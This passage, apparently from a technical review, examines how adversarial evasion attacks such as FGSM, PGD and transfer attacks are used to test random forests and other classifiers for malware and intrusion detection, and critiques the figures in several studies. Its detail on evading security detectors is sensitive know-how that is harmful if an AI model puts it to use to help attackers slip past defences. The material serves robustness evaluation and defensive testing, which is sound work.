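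This suggests that the forests may have been responding mainly to their inputs being changed at all, rather than to their being changed in a harmful direction. Guessing would give an error near 50% on a task with two roughly equal classes. At a budget of 5, three of the ten substitutes drove every other target to an error of 100%, while the forests' errors stopped at 78%. This explanation is an inference, but it fits both the early collapse and the levelling off.

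The forests looked far stronger on Android malware, where the attack could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes/no features. With so few changes, an attack is unlikely to reach features in all the trees. FGSM, by contrast, can move every feature at once, so it works well against forests whose thresholds lie very close to common feature values. A forest that fails against FGSM may still withstand an attacker who can change only a few features.

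### Dividing a limited number of queries

When queries are limited, each one used to train the substitute leaves one fewer for attacks, but too little training gives a poor substitute. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021), in *AMEBA*, criticise the usual procedure because it finishes training before the first attack. The best time to switch from training to attacking isn't known in advance.

At each query, AMEBA uses Thompson sampling to choose between training the substitute and attacking the target. To train, it asks the target for one more label and retrains the substitute. This succeeds if the substitute's cross-validated accuracy on the target's labels goes up. To attack, it submits an input that already fools the substitute, and this succeeds if the target is fooled too. AMEBA keeps a count of successes and a count of failures for each action, both starting at 1. Before each query,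 it draws a random number for each action from a Beta distribution whose parameters are that action's two counts, and normally takes the action with the higher draw. An action that keeps succeeding is chosen more often, but the other is still tried occasionally.

Calzavara and colleagues tested it on spam, wine-quality and RNA data, with a linear support vector machine as the substitute and 1,000 queries in total. They compared it with 15 fixed ways of dividing the queries, in which the attacker trained the substitute on between 100 and 800 labelled inputs and used the remaining queries to attack. The table gives the number of successful evasions of a random forest. Perturbation budgets are Euclidean distances on features scaled to between 0 and 1.

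| Data | Budget | Best fixed division | AMEBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.10 | 245 | 395 |
| Spambase | 0.15 | 462 | 560 |
| Wine Quality | 0.20 | 230 | 241 |
| Wine Quality | 0.25 | 406 | 454 |
| CodRNA | 0.10 | 290 | 411 |
| CodRNA | 0.15 | 475 | 560 |

On Spambase, the fixed division had the higher transfer rate, 89% to 94% of attempts against 78% to 84% for AMEBA, but AMEBA produced more successful attacks because it made more attempts. At budget 0.10, these rates imply 470 to 510 attempts for AMEBA and 260 to 275 for the fixed division. AMEBA made more partly because it sets aside inputs that fail to fool the substitute and retries them after more training, which the fixed divisions do not do. A fixed procedure with retries would have been harder for AMEBA to beat.

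Attacks on Spambase transferred less well to logistic regression than to the forest (66% at budget 0.10), although logistic regression is much more similar to the linear substitute. Similarity between model families evidently does not predict transfer well.

Someone testing their own forest can query it almost without limit, so the switching problem mostly disappears. The study still matters for interpreting tests of a remote model, since few evasions may only mean that the attacker divided the queries badly.

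### FGSM ahead of PGD on a malware detector

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, report that FGSM transferred to a forest better than PGD did. The target was a forest of 200 trees, trained on 30 features from a sample of 9,693 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. The substitute was a small neural network with two hidden layers, trained on the forest's labels. PGD took ten steps of ε/4. The budgets are in standard deviations, because the study rescaled every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On 1,195 test programs, the forest gave the wrong label at these rates:

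| ε | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

Alevcan and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures include programs that the forest misclassified before the attack. The forest's clean accuracy was 88.20%, so it misclassified 11.8% of the programs at ε = 0. At ε = 0.15, FGSM lowered accuracy to 47.1%, so it evaded the forest on at least 46.6% of the programs that the forest had originally classified correctly.

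The substitute was only 73.97% accurate, which Alevcan and colleagues consider adequate. The forest was 88.20% accurate, so with two classes the models could agree on anywhere from 62% to 86% of the test programs. If the substitute mislabels a program before the attack begins, its gradient may not show which changes would fool the forest.

They argue that FGSM does better because PGD overfits, meaning that its repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the substitute that the forest doesn't share. The published numbers don't support this well. The transfer score is the forest's error rate divided by the substitute's, so one can recover the substitute's error rate from the two printed figures. It is about 66% for both attacks at every budget ε. If PGD were overfitting, it should have fooled the substitute more often than FGSM did. The constant rate also contradicts the text, which describes a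 success rate on the substitute that rises with ε.

A simpler explanation than overfitting is that FGSM may have done better because its larger changes crossed more split thresholds. FGSM changes every feature with a non-zero slope by the full ε, while PGD can step back and forth and end with a smaller change. PGD's changes were on average 21.4% smaller in Euclidean length. To test this explanation, one could push each of PGD's changes out to the full ε, keeping its sign, and give the result to the forest. If PGD then does as well as FGSM, overfitting was not the cause.

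The reported significance test (p < 0.002) compares the two attacks across eight budgets, all with the same forest and the same substitute. It shows that the gap was consistent for this pair of models, but another substitute might rank the attacks differently. A separate limit, unrelated to transfer, is that the attacks could change features in ways that didn't correspond to a working program.

### A forest that fell from 99.98% to 26.8%

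The most dramatic recent result comes from *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Mayank Raj and colleagues. They trained a random forest and two neural networks to sort network flows into benign traffic and eleven kinds of attack. The substitute was one of the networks, which the study calls a CNN although its six hidden layers are fully connected. It learned from true labels on the same 985,128 training flows as the forest. Both models were over 99% accurate on clean data, so they must have agreed on at least 99% of the test flows. The accuracies under attack were:

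| Attack | ε | Substitute (CNN) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that the thresholds make forests brittle and recommend the CNN for intrusion detection. However, their results look unusual for a transferred attack. Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, the substitute misclassified 4.5% of flows and the forest misclassified 73.2%, so most of the inputs that fooled the forest did not fool the model they were designed for. Increasing ε tenfold barely changed the results.

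The levelling off has a recognisable form. The study also reports a weighted F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the flows given a label deserve it) with recall (how many flows of a class receive its label) and averages over the classes by size. Suppose a model puts every input into one class that makes up a share s of the data. Its accuracy is s, and its weighted F1 is

s · 2s/(1 + s) = 2s²/(1 + s)

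For s = 0.266 this gives 0.112, the forest's reported score at ε = 0.05. Benign traffic makes up 26.9% of the test flows, and no other class is close to that share, so the forest probably classified nearly all the altered flows as benign.

The per-class findings suggest that the forest did not label every flow benign. If it had, the benign F1 would be about 0.42 and the brute-force F1 would be zero. According to the study's text, however, benign classification "essentially failed completely" at ε = 0.01, and brute-force attacks were the only category with an F1 score above 0.4. The five denial-of-service classes also make up 26.7% of the test flows, so a forest that recognised only those classes, with its errors spread over them in the right proportions, could produce the same accuracy and weighted F1. A confusion matrix for the attacked forest would show which explanation is correct, but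 the study does not include one. The difference matters to a network operator because a detector that labels everything benign misses every attack, while the alternative is a detector that raises an alarm on every flow.

Several causes could produce such a collapse, and the published results do not decide between them. All of the following are inferences.

The features include an encoded flow ID and a timestamp, and FGSM changes both. The flow ID is only a label for a connection. If the codes ran evenly from one to a million, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow's code by about 2,900 places, to an unrelated connection. As for the timestamps, *ACI-IoT-2023*, the paper that introduces the data, describes five days of collection, and the Army Cyber Institute, which publishes the data, lists "Attack Timesheets" among the files. The attacks therefore probably ran in scheduled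 periods, which a tree could learn from the timestamps alone. The Hugging Face page for IoT-23, a different collection of device traffic, warns against training on timestamps or addresses for a similar reason.

If flows were spread evenly over the five days, ε = 0.01 would shift a timestamp by about 21 minutes and ε = 0.1 by about three and a half hours. Many flows in a long attack period would still fall within it after a 21-minute shift, so timestamp shifts alone probably don't explain a collapse that is complete at the smallest budget.

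The scaling of the other features is a stronger candidate. Raj and colleagues describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the feature range, but their features are measured in standard deviations, and a few extreme values can make a standard deviation very large. Suppose 99% of flows last up to one second and the remaining 1% last 1,000 seconds. The standard deviation is then about 100 seconds, so ε = 0.01 moves each duration by about a second, which is the whole range of ordinary flows. Changes this large would push flows across many thresholds in either direction. Larger budgets would add few errors because ε = 0.01 would already have caused most of them.

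A coding error would produce similar results. If the forest had been trained on data scaled differently from the attack code's inputs, it would give nearly the same answer to most inputs at every ε. The study describes a single scaling step for all models, which makes this error less likely, but it does not report running unaltered inputs through the attack code. It also says its code is available but gives no link.

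In contrast, Zaro's random forest still detected 100.0% of malicious flows under transferred FGSM. The two studies measure different things. Zaro counts a malicious flow as detected even if the model labels it as the wrong type of attack, while Raj and colleagues count a port scan labelled as a ping sweep as an error. A forest that labelled every flow a port scan would score 36% on Raj and colleagues' accuracy measure and 100% on Zaro's detection measure. Differences in scaling, in the substitute model and in how far common feature values lie from the nearest thresholds could account for the rest of the gap.

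### A random-sign control

A cheap experiment can separate the effect of the attack's direction from the effect of moving the input at all. For each test input, replace the signs that FGSM took from the substitute with coin flips:

x′ = x + ε · r, where each rᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

The control changes each feature by the same amount as FGSM, so the two perturbations are equal in the L∞ norm and in Euclidean length. It must also use the same clipping and rounding, and it should not change features that FGSM left alone because their slope was zero. For PGD, the control keeps the size of each feature's change and randomises only its sign.

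On a smooth model, random signs change the score much less than FGSM does because their effects mostly cancel. For a linear score with n equal weights, FGSM's shift is typically about √n times as large as the shift from random signs, or about five and a half times with 30 features. On the example forest at (0.60, 0.40) with ε = 0.15, evasion requires lowering both features, so random signs succeed one time in four, while signs from a good substitute succeed every time.

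The possible outcomes for the forest's accuracy are:

| Transferred FGSM | Random signs | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The substitute found directions that harm the forest, so the attack transferred. |
| Low | Low | Displacement alone explains most of the damage, or the attack code is faulty. |
| High | High | The attack did not transfer. The forest may still be easy to evade. |
| High | Low | The substitute's directions are less harmful than chance, so check the sign of the step and the labels. |

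If a forest's accuracy falls from 95% to 40% under transferred FGSM but only to 85% under random signs, displacement alone accounts for 10 points of the drop and the substitute's directions account for the other 45.

When both figures are low, the run with ε = 0 shows whether the code is at fault. If the code is sound, the evading inputs are genuine, but the forest is sensitive to noise in general, so the result is little evidence about whether attacks transfer from neural networks to trees. To find out which features cause the damage, the tester can repeat the control with suspect ones held fixed, such as flow IDs and timestamps in the data used by Raj and colleagues. Another useful check is to step in the exact opposite direction to FGSM, which should do less harm than the attack if the substitute imitates the forest well.

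Raj and colleagues nearly ran this control. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. On average, this noise has the same Euclidean length as random signs at those values of ε, although about a third of the individual changes exceed ε. They rate the forest as unsuitable under such shifts but do not report its accuracy, which would have shown how much of the 73-point drop needed an attack.

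One random draw per input is enough when there are hundreds of thousands of test inputs. With the malware study's 1,195 inputs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the tester should average over several draws. Keeping the best of many draws for each input would make the control an attack itself, and its success rate would no longer be comparable with that of a single FGSM step.

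## Why one step at a small budget is a weak test

FGSM tests only one altered version of each input, even when the substitute model gives the correct sign for every feature. Any attack can miss altered inputs that the forest would misclassify, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound is loose when the attack is weak.

The bound can be very loose. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey attacked one random forest for network intrusion detection with several methods and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. The average was 80.6% under their finite-difference attack, which used over 800 queries per input at each budget. It was 18.4% under Square Attack, a random search guided by the forest's output probabilities, which used only 150.

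The loss function can also loosen the bound. Gradient attacks look for inputs with a high loss, but the tester wants to find inputs that get the wrong label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the usual losses are upper bounds on the classification error, so raising the loss doesn't guarantee a mistake. With three or more classes, even the input with the highest loss in the box may keep its correct label, and *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a small network where this happens.

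The same can happen with a forest. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and the box contains one point with class probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 and another with 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The cross-entropy loss is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second. An attack that maximises the loss returns the first point, which the forest classifies correctly, and misses the second, which the forest misclassifies. This problem does not arise with two classes, because if the forest misclassifies any point in the box, it also misclassifies the point with the lowest probability for the true class.

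### One corner of the box

A box in d features has 2ᵈ corners, which is over a trillion for a table with 40 columns. FGSM tests at most one of them, and a forest's score can fall and rise again between the original input and that corner.

At (0.60, 0.40), one step with ε = 0.15 evades the example forest. A step with ε = 0.25 jumps over the evading region to (0.35, 0.15), where all three trees vote "attack" again. FGSM with the correct signs succeeds on this input only for ε from 0.10 to just under 0.20, although an attacker with a budget of 0.25 could make one of these smaller changes.

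Trying the other corners at ε = 0.25 doesn't help, since all four corners get three votes for "attack". The evading inputs are in the interior of the box and fill 4% of it.

Taking ten steps of 0.025 instead of one step of 0.25 brings the attack through the evading region. Suppose the signs come from a linear substitute, so they never change:

| After step | Input | Votes for "attack" |
|---|---|---|
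| 3 | (0.525, 0.325) | 3 |
| 5 | (0.475, 0.275) | 1 |
| 7 | (0.425, 0.225) | 1 |
| 9 | (0.375, 0.175) | 3 |
| 10 | (0.350, 0.150) | 3 |

Steps 4 and 8 land exactly on thresholds, where rounding can decide the vote. The path is inside the evading region at step 5 but ends outside it, at the same point as FGSM. Code that submits only the final input to the forest, and not the intermediate ones, would record the attack as a failure.

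Changing the substitute also solves this problem. On a smoothed copy of the forest with τ = 0.10, the slopes reverse near the middle of each strip where a tree votes "benign", so PGD moves back and forth inside the evading region and is still there after the tenth step.

If only one gradient is available, the tester can step in the direction given by its signs and try several distances up to ε. Trying ten distances takes one gradient computation and ten forest predictions, and on this input it would find the evading region that a single step of 0.25 misses.

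Overshoot sometimes shows up in published results as measured accuracy that rises with ε. True robust accuracy can never rise with ε, because the box for a larger ε contains the box for a smaller one. In the study by Raj and colleagues, the forest's accuracy under PGD rose from 26.6% at ε = 0.05 to 28.0% at ε = 0.1, so some flows that evaded the forest at the smaller budget must have failed to do so at the larger one. The fix is to count an input as evaded at ε if the attack succeeded at ε or at any smaller budget.

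### Networks that learned to defeat a single step

Neural network researchers learned how misleading single-step tests can be through adversarial training, in which they trained models on inputs altered by an attack. FGSM was attractive for this because it takes little compute.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined an image classifier that had been trained against single-step attacks and had withstood them. They observed that this training has two solutions. The network can become robust throughout the box, or its loss surface can curve near the training inputs so that the gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attacker. Both solutions give a low loss on the attacked inputs.

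Their measurements supported the second solution. They used a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, with a budget of 16/256 on 10,000 images. The attack caused an error rate of 26.6% when computed on the trained network itself, and 36.3% when computed on a different, undefended network and then transferred. The attack worked better without access to the trained network's internals, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues later listed. The gradients hadn't vanished, since they were on average larger than those of an undefended network, but they were misleading.

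Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured how complete the failure can be. They trained networks on small colour images with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
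| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues call the collapse to zero catastrophic overfitting. They suggested that the failed networks had adapted to a restricted set of perturbations, since both failed versions of FGSM push every pixel to the edge of the box. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this by training with PGD while moving every perturbation to a corner. That network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training on corners wasn't the problem. The paper's explanation is that a random start helps by making the average perturbation smaller, since FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A random start helps less as ε grows. At 16/255, training with one gave 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared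 with 30.65% for PGD training.

Some of the failed networks behave like the example forest at ε = 0.25. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes networks that appear robust to a perturbation of the maximum size but give wrong answers for a smaller one, an effect called decision boundary distortion. Training caused the distortion in those networks, but a forest can have it without such training, because any tree that tests a feature twice can have a narrow strip with a different vote.

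Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that accuracy under a particular attack is a proxy for worst-case accuracy, and that a model may improve on the proxy without becoming more accurate in the worst case. They attacked several recently proposed defences with gradient-free optimisation methods and reduced their accuracy to near zero.

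Evaluators of neural networks have since moved to collections of attacks. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust image classifiers, relies on AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is still insufficient, because AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case. High accuracy under attack could reflect a strong defence or attacks that are weak against that model. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks would also fail on a forest, for the same reason as FGSM.

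### What a small budget leaves out

The input (0.60, 0.40) has a minimal evasion distance of 0.10, so no attack on it can succeed at ε = 0.05. A report that the forest resisted FGSM at that budget would be correct for this input, and even an exact search would find no successful attack, but the test does not show what happens at 0.10.

A curve of robust accuracy against ε is more informative. It contains the same information as the distribution of minimal evasion distances d(x), with d(x) set to zero if the model already misclassifies x. If the curve falls from 80% at ε = 0.05 to 50% at ε = 0.10, then 30% of the test inputs have d(x) above 0.05 and at most 0.10.

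The ranking of two models by accuracy under attack can reverse as the perturbation budget grows. Suppose forests A and B both correctly classify the same ten test inputs. Forest A has a minimal evasion distance of 0.075 for all ten, while forest B has a distance of 0.03 for three and 0.30 for the other seven.

| ε | Forest A | Forest B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 70% |
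| 0.20 | 0% | 70% |

Forest A looks more robust at ε = 0.05, but forest B looks more robust by a wide margin at 0.10. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing results at a single budget with curves that show robustness across a range of budgets. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that the choice of ε and norm can heavily bias a comparison and recommended curves as the standard tool. More recently, Scionis and colleagues changed the budget used in AutoAttack rankings, and all ten of their models for ImageNet, a large image data set, moved by at least two places under the L∞ norm.

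Without an exact search, the tester has to build the curve from the smallest evading change that an attack found for each input. These changes are at least as large as the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. The gap may differ between models. If an attack finds nearly minimal changes for a neural network but unnecessarily large ones for a forest, the forest's curve will look better for that reason alone.

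In the L∞ norm, the smallest change that evades a forest equals the gap between one of the input's feature values and a split threshold, because the nearest evading inputs fill a box bounded by such thresholds. If a yes/no feature is coded as 0 or 1 with a threshold at 0.5, changing it by less than 0.5 has no effect on the forest's output. On data made up of such features, a curve measured only up to ε = 0.3 would be flat even if flipping a single feature would evade the forest.

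Many studies condense the curve into one number. The robustness index in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* is the average height of the curve up to a maximum budget:

RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

For the true curve, this index equals the average of min(d(x), ε_max) over the test inputs, divided by ε_max. Distances beyond ε_max count as ε_max. With ε_max = 0.05, forest A scores 1.00 and forest B 0.88. With ε_max = 0.30, they score 0.25 and 0.73. Which forest looks better therefore depends on the maximum budget, just as it depends on ε in a test at a single budget, and indices with different maximum budgets are not comparable.

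*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) describes two alternatives. One measures the area between the curve and the accuracy of random guessing. The other sets a minimum acceptable accuracy and measures the range of perturbations over which the model stays above it, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. On the intrusion-detection forest, Square Attack reduced accuracy to near zero at every budget above 0.167. An operator would probably learn more from that than from the index of 0.184.

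### When ten steps do less than one

PGD with several steps can be weaker than FGSM if the steps are too short. In their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) ran both attacks on small neural networks with budgets up to 0.30. On phishing website data, FGSM at ε = 0.30 lowered accuracy from about 91% to 30%, but PGD lowered it only to about 72%. They attributed the difference to projection, which they thought made PGD's perturbations smaller on normalised features.

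Their later paper, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, varied the step size but kept the number of steps at ten. The table below shows the results on UNSW-NB15, a network-traffic data set. A lower robustness index means a stronger attack. The middle column is calculated from the step size and the maximum budget of 0.30.

| Attack | Farthest a feature can move | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
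| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

The ranking follows the middle column. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, ε = 0.30. Only the two largest step sizes can move a feature by the full 0.30, and they are the only ones that beat FGSM.

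Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, but the paper treats them as covering the full 0.30 and concludes that PGD recovers its strength at large budgets. If a step would carry a feature past the edge of the box, clipping puts the feature on the edge, where FGSM also puts it. Clipping should therefore not cause the weakness that the paper attributes to it at small budgets, such as ε = 0.033. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 should fall behind only above ε = 0.10, where it runs out of steps before reaching the edge.

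Above that point, the projection has no effect. Starting from the original input, PGD returns the same altered inputs for ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.30, so its accuracy curve is flat between them. The phishing result in the earlier paper fits this pattern. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 91% to 72% by ε = 0.10 and then stays there, the robustness index is 0.75, close to the reported 0.76. A curve that flattens where ε equals the number of steps multiplied by the step size is a strong sign that the attack could not move the inputs any farther.

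Rajhans and Khawarey recommend setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but a feature reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient sign never changes, because no extra steps remain to make up for a reversal. Wong and colleagues used 50 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255, enough to cover the budget more than twelve times. The malware study by Alevcan and colleagues took ten steps of ε/4, so too little total movement can't by itself explain why FGSM did better there.

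The experiments in the table used a neural network, but the same mistake affects tests of a forest when the tester runs PGD on a substitute. Before comparing FGSM with PGD, the tester should therefore measure how far each attack moved the features and check that accuracy doesn't drop further when the number of steps doubles.

The earlier paper also reports some robustness indices that are higher than clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy at any ε, so its average over ε can't either. After adversarial training, the network for UNSW-NB15 had a clean accuracy of 0.73 but robustness indices of 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Either the attacks turned some wrong answers into right ones or the figures contain a mistake.

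### A clinical audit score built on FGSM

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) rates medical prediction models with a Security Posture Score from 0 to 100. Robustness to a single FGSM step has the largest weight, at 35%. Resistance to attacks that reveal whether a patient was in the training data counts for 25%, calibration of the predicted probabilities for 20%, and resistance to a simple decision-based attack for 20%. A model that scores at least 80 gets the verdict "PRODUCTION".

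For the FGSM part, the auditor fits a logistic regression to 30% of the training data and uses it as the substitute. The budget is 0.15 on breast-cancer data in raw units and 0.05 on standardised intensive-care data. The auditor alters 100 test inputs and measures how much the target's AUROC falls. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score is

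s = max(0, 1 − (AUROC before − AUROC after))

This test has most of the weaknesses described above. It takes one step at one budget, and since the substitute is linear, it moves every positive case by the same vector and every negative case by the opposite vector. The results were:

| Model | Breast cancer | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.767 |
| Random forest | 0.521 | 0.324 |
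| XGBoost with adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The forest's score of 0.521 on the breast-cancer data means that the attack left it barely better than chance. Its AUROC was above 0.99 before the attack, so by the formula it must have fallen to between 0.51 and 0.53. Eniolade's text describes a fall from 1.0 to 0.5 as scoring near 0, but the formula gives 0.5. On the intensive-care data, the forest's AUROC fell to 0.324 at most, so it ranked most pairs of patients the wrong way round. A stronger attack could only confirm or worsen these failures.

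XGBoost's perfect scores are much harder to interpret. Eniolade writes that adversarial training may have made the model resistant, or that the substitute logistic regression may never have found directions that matter to XGBoost. He says the evaluation can't separate these explanations and suggests reporting the substitute's AUROC on clean data. That would reveal a poor substitute, but a substitute can predict well and still have slopes that don't help in attacking XGBoost. Training also added FGSM examples at each boosting round, and as with the networks of Tramèr and colleagues, success against the kind of attack used in training is weak evidence about other attacks.

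The decision-based part of the audit gives some independent evidence. It starts from 50 correctly classified patients and moves each one in steps of 0.05 towards the nearest patient of the opposite class, until the predicted label changes or 100 steps have passed. The score is the average number of steps divided by 100. On the intensive-care data, XGBoost scored 0.440 and the forest 0.416, so the two models' boundaries were about equally far away along these paths, although their FGSM scores were 1.000 and 0.324. The walk doesn't search for the smallest change that flips the label, so it can't settle whether XGBoost is far more robust, but it gives little support to that idea. On the breast-cancer data the scores were 0.999 and 1.000, so nearly every walk ran out of steps before the label changed because the test, like PGD with short steps, didn't move the patients far enough.

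The verdict depends on which reading is right. XGBoost scored a total of 90.41 on the breast-cancer data. If a better attack lowered its AUROC by 0.30, it would lose 10.5 points and fall below the threshold for "PRODUCTION". Eniolade also notes that the weights and thresholds come from his own companion preprint, which has not had independent peer review.

The study mainly tested whether AI agents could carry out the audit on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each earned full marks on all 18 runs, and GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The instructions specified ε, the substitute and pseudocode for each attack, and the grader compared the agent's numbers with a reference solution's. Eniolade acknowledges that this tests implementation rather than the choice of attack. Full marks therefore show that an agent can follow the specification, whether or not the specification measures robustness.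 An agent that replaced FGSM with a stronger attack and found XGBoost's score to be 0.5 instead of 1.0 would have lost most of its marks.

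## Choosing what the attacker may change, and by how much

In most of the tests described so far, the attack could change every feature by up to ε. Few real attackers can do that. A fraudster can choose the amount of a payment but not the age of the cardholder, so a test that changes both features measures robustness to an attack the fraudster couldn't carry out. Before running any attack, the tester should write down what the attacker can do, because someone who picks the changeable features after seeing the results can make the same forest look robust or fragile.

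Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, describe an attacker by objective, knowledge and capabilities. For a forest that detects denial-of-service traffic, which overloads a server with requests, a full specification might read:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The forest labels a malicious flow "benign". A wrong attack label does not count. |
| Access | The attacker sees only the label and can submit 1,000 flows. |
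| Changeable features | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| Direction | The attacker can add delay, packets and padding but cannot remove any. |
| Size | Each of these features can at most double. |
| Relations | Counts are whole numbers, and bytes per second equals bytes divided by duration. |

The attacker's goal alone can change the result a great deal. In *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification*, Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023) attacked a random forest on Bot-IoT, a collection of traffic from a test network of connected devices. The forest's accuracy on malicious flows fell to about 65% when any wrong label counted as a success, but only to 87.50% when the label had to be "benign". For XGBoost the figures were about 65% and 97.14%. An operator who wants to know how many attacks would pass unnoticed needs the second figure in each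 pair.

Deciding which features an attacker controls takes knowledge of the domain, and specialists disagree. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts features into those the attacker sets directly, those the attacker influences indirectly and those outside the attacker's control, and lets the attack change only the first group. Debicha and colleagues use a similar division, while Zaro has a single list of changeable features. They treat some common features differently:

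| Feature | Debicha and colleagues | Li | Zaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | Changeable | Changeable | Changeable |
| Bytes received | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Packets per second | Follows from other features | Fixed | Changeable |
| Protocol | Fixed | Changeable on one data set | Fixed |
| TCP flags | Not listed | Changeable if the sender sets them | Fixed |

Zaro's list contains 42 of 82 features, based on the rule that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. The rule suits a flood or a port scan, but is less suited to botnet traffic, where the attacker's software runs on both the infected machine and the server it reports to, so the attacker can shape the replies too.

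### The scale behind ε

A budget of ε = 0.1 has no meaning until the tester says what the feature values were divided by. Take a packet count that runs from 0 to 50 in the training data, with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose that its logarithm, log(1 + count), has a standard deviation of 1. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can reach these whole counts:

| Scale | Starting from 10 packets | Starting from 40 packets |
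|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 10 only | 40 only |
| Min-max (0 to 50 becomes 0 to 1) | 5 to 15 | 35 to 45 |
| Z-score (divided by the standard deviation) | 10 only | 40 only |
| Standardised logarithm | 9 to 11 | 37 to 44 |

Setting ε in raw units is the hardest choice to justify when features have different ranges. Eniolade's audit used ε = 0.15 in raw units on breast-cancer data. If these are the Wisconsin data that come with scikit-learn, that budget is negligible for the mean area of a cell nucleus, which runs from about 144 to 2,501, but larger than the whole range of mean smoothness, which runs from about 0.05 to 0.16.

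Zaro's budgets apply to standardised logarithms, so a step of ε multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where x is the raw value and σ is the feature's standard deviation on the log scale. Across the 42 changeable features, the median factor was 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. These medians imply a typical σ of about 3.2, which makes one standard deviation roughly a 25-fold change. At ε = 0.2, the middle half of the features had factors from 1.4 to 2.8. Zaro treats changes of up to a doubling as plausible for an attacker who controls their own sending rate and packet sizes, and keeps ε = 0.5 as a stress test.

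Li uses min-max scaling, so ε = 0.05 allows a change of 5,000 bytes in a byte count with a range of 100,000. A flow that sends 200 bytes can therefore be raised to 5,200, which is 26 times the original. Zaro's ε = 0.2, at the median factor, allows only about 381. For a flow of 90,000 bytes, Li's budget allows 95,000, while Zaro's allows about 171,000 before clipping to the largest value in the training data. Comparing the two values of ε therefore doesn't show which attacker is stronger.

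Rounding a whole-number feature can erase a change or push it past the permitted limit, which matters especially for trees. The packet count, which ranges from 0 to 50, moves in steps of 0.02 after min-max scaling, so a change of 0.01 is half a packet. The numerical library NumPy rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. A count of 10 raised to 10.5 therefore goes back to 10, but a count of 11 raised to 11.5 becomes 12, a change of one full packet and twice what is permitted.

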